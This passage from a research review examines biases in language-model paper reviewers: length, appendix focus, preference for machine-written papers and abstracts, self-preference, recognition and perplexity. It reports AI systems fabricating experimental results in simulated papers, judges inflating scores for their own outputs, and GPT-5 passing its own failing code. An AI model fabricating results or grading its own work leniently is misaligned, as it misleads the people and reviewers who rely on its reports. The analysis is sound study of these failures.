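Part of this gap comes from the data. The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles, so each article's "expert" score is the average for the department that submitted it, which weakens any correlation. Kousha and Thelwall checked this with 500 individually scored articles from each of six health and life science fields. In clinical medicine, the correlations with complexity were then 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for the human scores, a smaller gap than before. However, the individual scores were Thelwall's own estimates, not those of specialists in each field.

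Even if the gap is real, complex wording may not be the cause. Abstracts with long words and sentences may describe more technical research, which ChatGPT may value more than the experts do. The rewriting experiment with whole papers supports this explanation, because sophisticated wording made almost no difference to scores, though that experiment used different models.

### Longer papers

*Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that language-model reviewers prefer longer text when they review whole papers. Three reviewing systems, all running on GPT-4o, reviewed 1,000 papers, and another model converted the reviews into ratings. Across six groups of papers sorted by length, the share of positive ratings rose from the shortest group to the longest, most clearly in two of the systems.

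This is only a correlation. Longer papers may contain more experiments, and the researchers did not check whether human reviewers also rated them higher. A small rise in scores can also greatly increase the share of positive ratings if many papers are just below the cutoff.

Another test in the same study suggests that length matters little. The researchers gave the systems only part of each paper, and the average ratings out of ten were:

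| Reviewing system | Title only | Title, abstract and introduction | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Review | 4.35 | 5.11 | 5.34 |
| AI Scientist | 2.96 | 3.36 | 3.41 |
| AgentReview | 4.83 | 5.76 | 5.82 |

Removing everything after the introduction lowered GPT-4o's ratings by only 0.05 to 0.23 points, although it removed most of the text and nearly all the evidence. If GPT-4o had strongly rewarded length or evidence, the ratings should have fallen much further. The small drop reflects badly on its judgment, since a paper without results deserves a far lower score, but it also limits how much of the rating could have come from length.

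Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models' ratings of economics papers rose with length up to about 23,000 words and then fell. Because this compares different papers, the fall may be partly due to very long papers being unfocused.

In the *LLM-REVal* simulation, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that machine-written papers were more concise than human ones and still scored higher. Length therefore does not outweigh every other factor, but the two groups of papers differed in too many ways to show that length has no effect.

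Comparing two versions of the same paper removes some of these differences. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) compared first drafts submitted to EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, with the final versions. With author names removed, gpt-oss-120b scored the final versions 0.12 points higher on a five-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B scored them 0.07 points higher. Two smaller models showed no significant change.

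But the authors had also revised their papers after reading the reviews, and the methods and results sections changed more than the introductions and conclusions. The scores may be higher because the papers were better.

### What models criticize in the appendix

Conferences usually limit the length of a paper's main text but not its appendix, where authors put proofs, extra experiments and technical details. Differences in total length between conference papers may therefore come largely from their appendices.

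In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) examined 2,000 papers and the weaknesses that reviewers listed. Two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) reviewed 800 recent papers with at least 15 pages of appendix, 200 each from ACL 2026, EMNLP 2026, COLM 2026 and ICLR 2027. Each model then reread the paper and its own review and named the one or two sections that each weakness came from.

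For comparison, GPT-6.1 Sol did the same with human reviews of 800 papers from ICLR 2021 to 2024, before reviewers used language models widely. The table shows the percentage of weaknesses in each group. The model figures are averages for the ICLR 2027 papers.

| | Involving the appendix | From the appendix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Language models | 62.0 | 14.2 |

This focus on appendices seems to be new, since fewer than 30% of the weaknesses GPT-5 listed involved the appendix. More than half of the weaknesses GPT-6 Astra listed came from appendix-related material, whether the researchers used the chat website, a coding tool, a PDF sent directly to the model or plain extracted text.

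The models' criticisms also differed from the human reviewers'. Presentation accounted for 32% of the human criticisms involving the appendix and 2% of the models'. The human complaints about presentation were often that authors had moved something essential to the appendix. The models' criticisms included requests for more runs and significance tests, and mismatches between the main text and the appendix. One such mismatch was an equation that gave a term a variable weight while the appendix reported a fixed weight of 1.0.

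Such a discrepancy could affect the paper's main result, so "bias" may not be the right word for the whole 62%. Most of those weaknesses also involved the main text, and the study did not measure how many were correct or important. Ghosh and colleagues accept that an error in an appendix is still an error, but argue that a review made up mostly of such details can miss the paper's central idea.

The comparison with human reviewers probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The human reviews covered papers with at least 10 pages of appendix instead of 15, so there may have been less to criticize. Human reviewers may also describe a problem without saying where it is, which makes it harder to trace to an appendix. But these two factors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 8% versus 62%.

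The share of weaknesses involving the appendix has also risen in human reviews, from 6.1% in those written in 2024 to 11.3% in 2025 and 27.6% in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying criticisms from language models, but note that the timing does not prove it. The 2026 figure also comes from the sample with the longer appendices.

None of this shows whether a larger appendix raises or lowers the score, because Ghosh and colleagues did not study scores. A larger appendix could have any of these effects:

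- If a model lists about eight weaknesses however long the paper is, a larger appendix may only replace criticisms of the main text, and the score may stay the same.
- If the model lists more weaknesses and lowers its score for each, authors lose points for reporting more details.
- If the model treats extra proofs and experiments as signs of careful work, the score rises. This is legitimate if the material really supports the claims.

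The rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues never mentioned an appendix and often scored below the originals, but they differed from the originals in too many other ways to tell whether the appendix mattered.

An author who cuts an appendix to avoid criticism could also lose points for leaving out details. Ghosh and colleagues advise against cutting appendices, because detailed ones help others reproduce the work.

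### How to test length on its own

The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of an author's name because adding text usually adds content. A regression that predicts scores at equal length, like AlpacaEval's, would not solve this. If longer papers score higher because they report more experiments, the regression would also remove the credit they deserve for those experiments.

The same difficulty arises with the length of reviews. Kim and colleagues found that ICML reviews were about 7% longer for papers under the permissive policy on language models, and that area chairs rated their quality 0.08 points higher on a standardized scale. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 0.04, but this does not show whether the chairs were impressed by length itself or the longer reviews contained more useful comments.

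An experiment on papers would have to change the length while keeping the information the same. For each paper, researchers could prepare:

1. a rewrite of the same length, to measure the effect of rewriting;
2. a padded version that repeats points already made and adds no results, methods or arguments;
3. a shortened version that keeps every claim, number and methodological detail;
4. a version with one useful new experiment, to check that the reviewer notices real improvements.

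A fair reviewer should give the padded version the same soundness grade as the rewrite, and perhaps a lower presentation grade, because repetition wastes the reader's time. The padded version contains no extra evidence, so extra evidence could not explain a higher soundness grade. Appendices need a similar test that compares the same paper with its real appendix, with no appendix, and with the real appendix plus redundant tables.

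The padded version could score higher because the model reads long documents less accurately and misses flaws, even if it does not favor length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Llama 3 8B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 87.8% without added context and fell by 12.3 percentage points with 30,000 added tokens (word fragments). It fell even when the added text was only blank space. To test this explanation, researchers could insert the same error into the short and padded papers and count how often the model finds it. If the model finds the error less often in the padded papers, poorer reading could explain their higher scores.

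*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which people gave higher quality ratings to reviews that the researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment in which LLM reviewers rate whole papers lengthened in the same way.

Zhang and Yang (2026) came closest to testing this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They shortened 24 machine-learning research proposals, keeping all the claims, to see whether length explained why Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 scored them differently. They chose proposals on which the two models differed unusually strongly. Their test therefore concerns the gap between the two models and does not establish whether a shorter proposal loses points.

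## Do they favor papers written by machines?

In a simulated conference, language models scored machine-written papers higher than human-written ones, and older models also preferred machine-written abstracts. At real conferences, reviewers who used a model showed little or no special preference for papers containing machine-written text.

Such results can reflect two different biases. A judge with a preference for machine-written text rates text from any language model above human text of equal quality. Self-preference is narrower, because the judge overrates text from its own model. If GPT-4o overrates papers from every model, including itself, by the same amount, it has a preference for machine-written text but no self-preference.

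### A conference with human and machine authors

The strongest sign of a preference for machine-written papers comes from *LLM-REVal*, the simulated conference with DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer. Li and colleagues took the 100 human-written papers from ten topics, such as image generation and hallucination in language models. They gave each paper's keywords to an automated research system, which wrote a rival paper. The system searched the literature, generated ideas with DeepSeek-R1, kept the idea it ranked highest and planned experiments. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the paper section by section in ICLR's official format.

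Each of the three simulated reviewers scored a paper before and after the authors' reply, and the area chair added a seventh score. The threshold for acceptance was an average of 6.

| | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Higher score of the two papers on the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The other 8% of pairs tied. The average scores differed by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance threshold lay between them, so many more machine-written papers got in.

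Li and colleagues first checked the reviewer on 100 human-written submissions to ICLR 2025. Its scores correlated at 0.50 with the human scores and predicted 73.7% of the decisions. The check was fairly easy because the rejected papers all had official scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9. It provides little evidence of how well the reviewer judges papers near the threshold, where most of the simulated papers were.

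The researchers repeated the comparison with other reviewers on three of the ten topics:

| Reviewer | Human-written | Machine-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

They also list Qwen3 as a reviewer but give no scores for it in this comparison. The individual differences are uncertain because there were only ten human papers per topic, but all three models scored the machine-written papers higher. Gemini showed the largest difference, although it had no part in writing them. DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the ideas, did not stand out. If these scores reflect a bias, it looks like a general preference for machine-written papers rather than self-preference.

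### Invented results

The machine-written papers had an advantage unrelated to their prose, because the research system predicted their results instead of running experiments. Experiments would have taken too long, and the models' coding skills were limited.

A researcher whose method fails on one of four datasets has an awkward result to explain. A system that makes up its numbers can report success on all four, and it can add comparisons with rival methods without running any experiments. Those comparisons may strongly affect a model's review, since Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models criticize missing comparisons with rival methods more often than human reviewers do.

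A reviewer that assumes the reported results are real could therefore rate the machine-written papers higher even if it has no bias toward machine prose. This would still be a serious failure to detect fabrication, since invented results provide no evidence, but a human reviewer might make the same mistake.

### The human check

To find out whether people agreed with the model, Li and colleagues asked 13 annotators to compare 15 of the pairs without telling them who had written which paper. Two annotators judged each pair. The human paper won 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%), the machine-written paper won 10 (33.3%), and three were ties. DeepSeek-R1 had scored the machine-written papers in these pairs 0.8 points higher on average.

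The 17 to 10 split is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers. If the two kinds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. Six of the annotators had never reviewed a paper, and three co-wrote the study.

The annotators' choices are better evidence that people do not share the model's preference. DeepSeek-R1 preferred the machine-written paper in 72% of all pairs, excluding ties. Annotators with the same preference would have been very unlikely to choose it only 10 times out of 27.

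However, the researchers picked the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. Those pairs are likely to include the model's worst mistakes, so a random sample would probably have shown less disagreement. But this selection does not easily explain why people tended to favor the human-written papers. If the model's scores reflect quality at all, the machine-written papers in these pairs should have been unusually strong compared with the human-written ones.

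Before the annotators read the human-written papers, Li and colleagues removed the figures and appendices, which would have revealed the papers' origin. This probably made the human papers look worse, but they still won more often. It also means that the annotators and the model judged slightly different texts.

### Does style explain the higher scores?

Li and colleagues think the wording of the machine-written papers raised the reviewers' scores. They measured several features of the text and calculated how each correlated with the score across all 200 papers.

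| Feature | Human-written | Machine-written | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words, without appendices | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade level | 11.5 | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 4.24 | 5.27 | 0.20 |
| Share of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

The correlations are significant, but they are poor evidence that style caused the scores. Machine-written papers scored higher overall, so any feature more common in them will tend to correlate with the score, even if the invented results caused the higher scores. All five correlations have the sign this would produce. Calculating them among the human papers alone would have avoided the problem.

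The polishing test is more informative because it starts from human papers. A model reworded them paragraph by paragraph and was meant to preserve the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Most of the features in the table also moved toward the values typical of machine-written papers.

Part of this rise could be regression to the mean. The polished papers seem to have been a low-scoring group, since they started well below 5.94, the average for all 100 human papers. If half of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between papers, their average would rise to about 5.8 by chance. But Li and colleagues also report that scores kept rising as the model polished more of the text, which regression to the mean would not explain.

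Besides changing the style, polishing may make an argument easier to follow, which can justify a higher score. It may also remove hedges, and other experiments found that hedges lower scores. Comparing machine-polished papers with papers that people edited to the same extent would show whether machine wording itself affects scores.

Newer models do not always give machine rewrites higher scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored even Claude Opus 5's confident rewrites below the originals. This does not rule out a preference for machine-written text, because some of the originals may already have contained it and the rewrites differed from them in other ways, but a strong preference should have raised the rewrites' scores.

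### Choosing between human and machine abstracts

Having the human and the machine describe the same paper avoids the problem of invented results. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models the full text of 100 scientific papers without their abstracts and had each model write new ones. A model then saw a machine-written abstract next to the original and chose which paper to include in a literature review. The researchers asked for abstracts about as long as the originals, because the models otherwise wrote two to three times as much.

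They ran similar tests with product descriptions and film summaries. They also had people choose, to see whether the machine-written texts were simply better. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the machine-written description.

| Text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
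| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Film summaries by GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Film summaries by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, the models preferred the versions that people disliked. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's versions, so only the models' extra 17 percentage points of preference suggest a bias. The first version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for papers inconclusive for this reason. The researchers noted that models might write better abstracts than people, and that an abstract's style can fairly represent the style of the paper.

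The human figures are also rough. Only 13 research assistants took part, about six for each type of text. People could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. The 2024 version counted these answers in the human total. Without them, the human preference for GPT-4's abstracts would have been 65% instead of 60%, closer to the models' figures.

Another weakness makes the models' preference look smaller than it is. Models often choose whichever text comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this bias favors neither side, but it still pulls the result toward 50%. If a model picked the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the machine-written text in 90% of the rest, it would pick the machine-written text only 58% of the time overall. For the abstracts, the five models chose the first text 40% to 58% of the time, so the distortion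 was probably modest.

These results are evidence that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three open models from 2024 favor machine-written abstracts. They do not show how much this preference would change a review score, because a model reviewing a paper sees only one version of it, and the abstract is a small part of the text.

### Their own text, or any machine's?

The same five models wrote and judged the abstracts, so the data cover all 25 combinations of writer and judge. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used them to separate self-preference from a general preference for machine-written text. The formula is:

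share of choices won = average + writer + judge + γ × own text

The "writer" term measures how much all the judges like one model's texts, and the "judge" term measures how much one model likes machine-written texts in general. "Own text" is 1 if the writer and the judge are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference.

Suppose that GPT-4 chooses its own abstracts over human ones 80% of the time, but Llama's only 60% of the time. This looks like self-preference. But if Llama chooses GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and its own 62%, the two models largely agree that GPT-4 writes better ones. With these invented numbers, γ is the average for a model's own text minus the average for the other model's:

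γ = (80 + 62)/2 − (78 + 60)/2 = 2 percentage points

In the real data, the models chose their own abstracts over human ones 60.5% of the time and other models' abstracts over human ones 61.5% of the time, so the estimate of γ, the difference, is −1 percentage point. To test it, Żatuchin swapped the judges' names in all 120 possible ways and counted how often γ was at least as high, which gave a p-value of 0.74. Across abstracts, products and films, γ was 1.9 percentage points (p = 0.14).

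An analysis of the abstracts alone had about an 80% chance of detecting a self-preference of 4.6 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, discloses an interest in the answer. But the calculation uses public data, so others can check it.

Self-preference has appeared in other settings, but not consistently. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that tested 20 models as judges of equally good texts. Eight favored their own text and nine marked it down. Other studies in the same survey found that judges favored text from related models by roughly 3 to 12 points. Laurito and colleagues' data provide almost no evidence on this, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models from the same developer.

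### What real conference reviews show

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same favoritism in real conference reviews. Their word-frequency detector classed about 3% of the papers and 27% of the reviews at ICLR 2025 as LLM-assisted. For ICLR 2024 and 2025 together, the average ratings were:

| | Ordinary review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
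| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, both to LLM-assisted papers and to other papers, but the gap was larger for LLM-assisted papers. The regression, which compares papers in the same subject area, estimated the difference between the two gaps at 0.376 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53).

A comparison within papers gave a much smaller figure. Among papers that had reviews written both with and without LLM assistance, scores in the LLM-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher for LLM-assisted papers and 0.244 points higher for other papers. The extra advantage for LLM-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points (one-sided p = 0.058). A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.12.

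Among accepted papers, the regression gave +0.134 (p = 0.30). The confidence interval, from −0.12 to 0.39, includes the original +0.376, so this result does not show that the effect disappears. Only 164 of the 23,590 pairs had both an LLM-assisted paper and an LLM-assisted review. Acceptance also depends on the ratings under study, so leaving out rejected papers can distort the comparison.

### How leniency imitates favoritism

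Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the extra kindness to leniency toward weak papers. They set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside rating was 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than ordinary reviews. For better papers, the gap nearly disappeared.

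LLM-assisted papers were also more often weak. They made up 6.2% of the papers with a set-aside rating of 3 or lower, but 2.2% of those with a rating of 8 or higher.

A rough calculation from their figures shows how far this explanation goes. About 52% of the LLM-assisted papers in the comparison were in the weakest group, compared with 27.5% of the others. Suppose that LLM-assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing to the rest. Then:

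- LLM-assisted papers gain 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points on average.
- Other papers gain 0.275 × 0.45 = 0.12 points on average.

Leniency alone could account for the difference of 0.11, which is close to the +0.096 found within papers. But 0.11 is less than a third of the regression's +0.376. The rest of that +0.376 must come from other differences between the papers or from real favoritism.

Some of the study's results do suggest real favoritism. Among papers of middling quality, the regression still showed extra leniency of about 0.5 points toward LLM-assisted ones, which was significant. Sharma and colleagues discount this because the comparison within papers found no significant difference at any quality level. That comparison is more trustworthy, but each of its two middle groups contained fewer than 70 LLM-assisted papers, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

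The other conferences point weakly the same way. This table shows the extra kindness to LLM-assisted papers, with p-values in brackets.

| Papers | Regression | Within the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024–25, all | +0.376 (below 0.001) | +0.096 (0.058) |
| ICLR 2024–25, accepted | +0.134 (0.30) | +0.121 (0.16) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | +0.281 (0.19) | +0.269 (0.14) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | +0.183 (0.031) | +0.151 (0.096) |

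The regression estimate for ICML 2025 was +0.085 (p = 0.39). The study's main text describes the NeurIPS and ICML results as null, although the NeurIPS 2025 regression was significant. Many of these estimates use the same reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They are compatible with no favoritism, but also with a bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

Even a real bonus would not prove that LLM-assisted reviewers like machine-written text. The regression would give the same positive figure if reviewers working without an LLM marked papers down for sounding machine-written and LLM-assisted reviewers did so less.

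### GPT-4o reviewing alone

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers, 60 of them LLM-assisted, to see what a model does when no person sets the score. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the original reviews.

GPT-4o scored the LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers had, and the others 1.62 points higher. The difference of 0.625 points is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and larger than any of the estimates from real reviews. But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, and such a narrow range of scores can produce this difference without favoritism.

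Suppose that GPT-4o had given every paper 6.5. Ordinary human reviews gave LLM-assisted papers an average of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. GPT-4o would then seem 2.35 points kinder to the first group and 1.38 points kinder to the second, an apparent favoritism of 0.97 from a reviewer that treats all papers alike. The real figure was smaller, which suggests that GPT-4o scored the LLM-assisted papers somewhat lower than the rest. (The human averages come from the full two-year dataset, so the comparison is approximate.)

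The accepted papers support this explanation. Their human ratings hardly differed between the two groups, so compression could not create a gap. The extra leniency was −0.04 points at ICLR, +0.03 at NeurIPS and +0.02 at ICML, and none of these figures was significant.

Models newer than GPT-4o are also lenient. Fichtl and colleagues found leniency in GPT-5, and *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that LLM-written reviews at ICLR 2026 gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for human reviews. Lenient LLM reviewers will seem to favor LLM-assisted papers wherever those papers are weaker on average.

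### Why the studies disagree

These studies cover very different kinds of "machine-written" papers. In *LLM-REVal*, models produced everything from the idea to the conclusion, while most LLM-assisted papers in the conference records were probably human research with some machine wording. The two findings are compatible, because a model could favor the first kind for its tidy structure and convenient results while giving little weight to wording.

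The detector also blurs the comparison in the conference records. It treats each text as a mixture of human and machine writing:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the probability of the sentence's words in human writing, and Q is their probability in machine writing. The method finds the α that makes the whole text most probable, and the 15% threshold for LLM-assisted text applies to this α. Sharma and colleagues took the typical machine words from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the detector may miss text from Claude or Gemini and text that authors have edited carefully.

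The detection method flagged 3% of ICLR papers, but Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of researchers used language models somewhere in their work. Not all of them used the models for writing, but the "ordinary" papers almost certainly included some machine text. Mixing the groups tends to hide favoritism. The flagged papers may also have been weak because authors who leave obvious machine wording in a paper may be careless about other things.

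The reviewers also differed. DeepSeek-R1 set the scores in the simulation, while people set them at the conferences, and many of those people may have used a model only to write up opinions they already had. The conference records therefore suggest that LLM-assisted review shows little, if any, special favor to LLM-assisted papers, but they do not show how a model working alone would treat a wholly machine-written paper. *LLM-REVal* tests that, but it cannot separate the effect of the prose from that of the invented results.

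Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written by AI systems, provides some evidence from slightly newer models. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the submissions, and human experts also scored 79 of them. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' scores, differing by 0.91 points on average, followed by Claude at 1.09. The organizers had adjusted the models' instructions to make their scores track human ones. The conference had no human-written papers for comparison, so the differences could come from a general tendency to misjudge papers rather than a bias toward machine-written ones.

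A better experiment would start with real, unpublished results. Human researchers and several models would each write a paper from the same data, and the same models, along with human experts, would review all the versions one at a time. If every model favored the machine-written versions over the human-written ones more than the experts did, this would show a preference for machine-written text. Self-preference would require each model to give its own version a further bonus.

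## Why would a model prefer its own text, or fluent text?

A language model might overrate its own text because it recognizes the text, can predict it easily or shares training data with its writer. Training on human ratings might also have taught it to favor confident answers. A model may also choose its own answer without being biased, either because that answer is better or because the model judges all answers poorly. Experiments with chat answers, summaries and code suggest that poor judging explains most of the self-preference in earlier studies. Some models still show a real bias, and no single explanation accounts for all of it.

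### What does an answer deserve?

Self-preference has a simple definition:

self-preference = judge's score for its own output − score that output deserves

A model that chooses its own answer over a weaker model's 80% of the time is biased toward its own text only if its answer is actually better less often than that. To estimate how often the answer is better, researchers have used human votes, automated tests, and a panel of other judges.

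Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. They calculated

bias = agreement with votes for the judge's own answer − agreement with votes for the other answer

GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%), but with only 118 of the 278 votes against them (42.5%). The difference between these rates gives a bias of 0.52, the highest of eight models.

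This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measure assumes that the votes are right. GPT-4's answers won 88% of them. If its answer were really better in 95% of pairs, and people chose the worse answer by mistake 10% of the time, GPT-4 would win 86% of the votes, and 68% of the votes against it would be mistakes. A perfect judge would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, giving a "bias" of 0.67. By the same logic, a weak model would get a negative figure, as three small open models did.

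Tests that a computer can run avoid this problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. Each judge read a program and one test, and decided whether the program would pass. The researchers then looked only at tests the programs had failed:

ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures it passes

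When judging programs, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs failed and 1.9% of the tests unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of 20. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge is. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B.

GPT-5 is good at programming, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. In the easiest group, it passed none of its own failing programs.

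Chat answers and papers have no hidden tests, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as an outside standard. When Qwen2.5 72B's answers were compared with those of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen chose its own 52.3% of the time and the panel chose Qwen's 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated its answers. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to favor itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

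The panel is a rough standard. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, when chance would produce about 54. It also cannot reveal a bias that its members share. If all three models favor polished prose, polished answers will appear to deserve their high scores.

### Does the model recognize its own writing?

The idea that models favor text because they recognize it as their own comes from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model was then given its own summary alongside one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the one it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

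To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognized their own summaries. They trained GPT-3.5 to pick its own summary, using examples from 500 articles. As a control, they trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. They tested the models on different articles from the same collection. The scores below are the average confidence with which GPT-3.5 picked its own summary, and 0.5 means no tendency either way.

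| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN: recognition | CNN: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the one with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The model's preference for its own text rose along with its recognition of that text, although nobody had trained it to prefer anything. The effect also carried over between datasets. Training GPT-3.5 on XSUM raised its preference for its own CNN summaries from 0.43 to 0.75.

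Panickssery and colleagues note that the control tasks follow the same pattern and treat this as support for their explanation. But the controls also suggest a simpler one, that GPT-3.5 may have learned a single rule for choosing between two summaries and applied it to every question. Learning to pick the longer summary changed its answers to both of the other questions by almost the same amount, and the prompts were very similar, each requiring the answer "1" or "2". If the model did learn a single rule, training it to recognize its summaries would raise its preference for them even if recognition normally has no influence on its judgments.

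The results for Llama 2 are less tidy. After training on 500 XSUM articles, its recognition score on XSUM fell from 0.51 to 0.45.

In another test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source, sometimes swapping the labels. Swapping them lowered GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, so GPT-4 reacted to being told who wrote a text. But on the CNN summaries, the swap lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89, so something in the text itself mattered far more than the label. Llama 2 did not react to the labels.

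A model also finds it much harder to recognize its own writing when it sees only one text, as an LLM reviewer normally does. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it gave an average probability of 4% that it had written its own summaries and 20% that it had written Llama 2's. A reviewer that cannot recognize its own text could still favor it, but recognition becomes a less plausible explanation for the preference.

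The researchers describe their evidence for causation as initial, and they did not fully control for quality. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so some of GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was justified.

### Does familiar text score higher?

A model may instead favor text that it finds predictable, and its own text simply happens to be predictable. Perplexity measures this. Before each word, a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If the N words that actually follow have probabilities p1 to pN, then

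perplexity = (p1 × p2 × … × pN)^(−1/N)

Take a four-word phrase in which each word has a probability of 0.5. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had to guess between two equally likely words each time. If an unusual word with a probability of 1/512 replaces one of the four, the perplexity rises to 8. (Real models use word fragments, but the calculation is the same.)

Models write by choosing probable words, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them. Text from other models and conventional human prose can also have low perplexity. Unlike self-recognition, familiarity can therefore explain a preference for fluent text in general, not only for the model's own.

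Wataoka and colleagues used Chatbot Arena conversations to test whether model judges prefer more predictable text. They grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and counted how often the judge chose each answer. Four of six open models favored the lower-perplexity (more predictable) answer more strongly than people did, as did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models (all but dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This is the best evidence for the familiarity explanation, because a model that favored its own writing should have chosen it more often.

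The researchers in this study did not alter any answers, so predictable answers may also have had other features the judges favored, such as a standard format. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the explanation is untested on GPT-4, which had the highest measured self-preference.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest a partly benign explanation for the pattern, which is that surprising text may concern subjects the judge understands poorly. That would be a serious problem for research papers, because new ideas and unusual terms make a text less predictable. A reviewer with this bias could mark a paper down for being original.

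### Recognition and familiarity in one test

Pombal and colleagues compared the two explanations directly, using nine open-weight judges, whose internal probabilities outsiders can read. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, IFEval and HealthBench. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". HealthBench contains medical conversations with criteria written by people. Because a program can't check whether those criteria are met, the study used the judgments of a panel of five models as the standard.

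For each judge, the researchers sorted all outputs into four equal groups by perplexity and recalculated the self-preference ratio within each group. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have fallen to 1. They also asked each judge whether it had written each of its own outputs, and calculated separate ratios for the "yes" and "no" answers.

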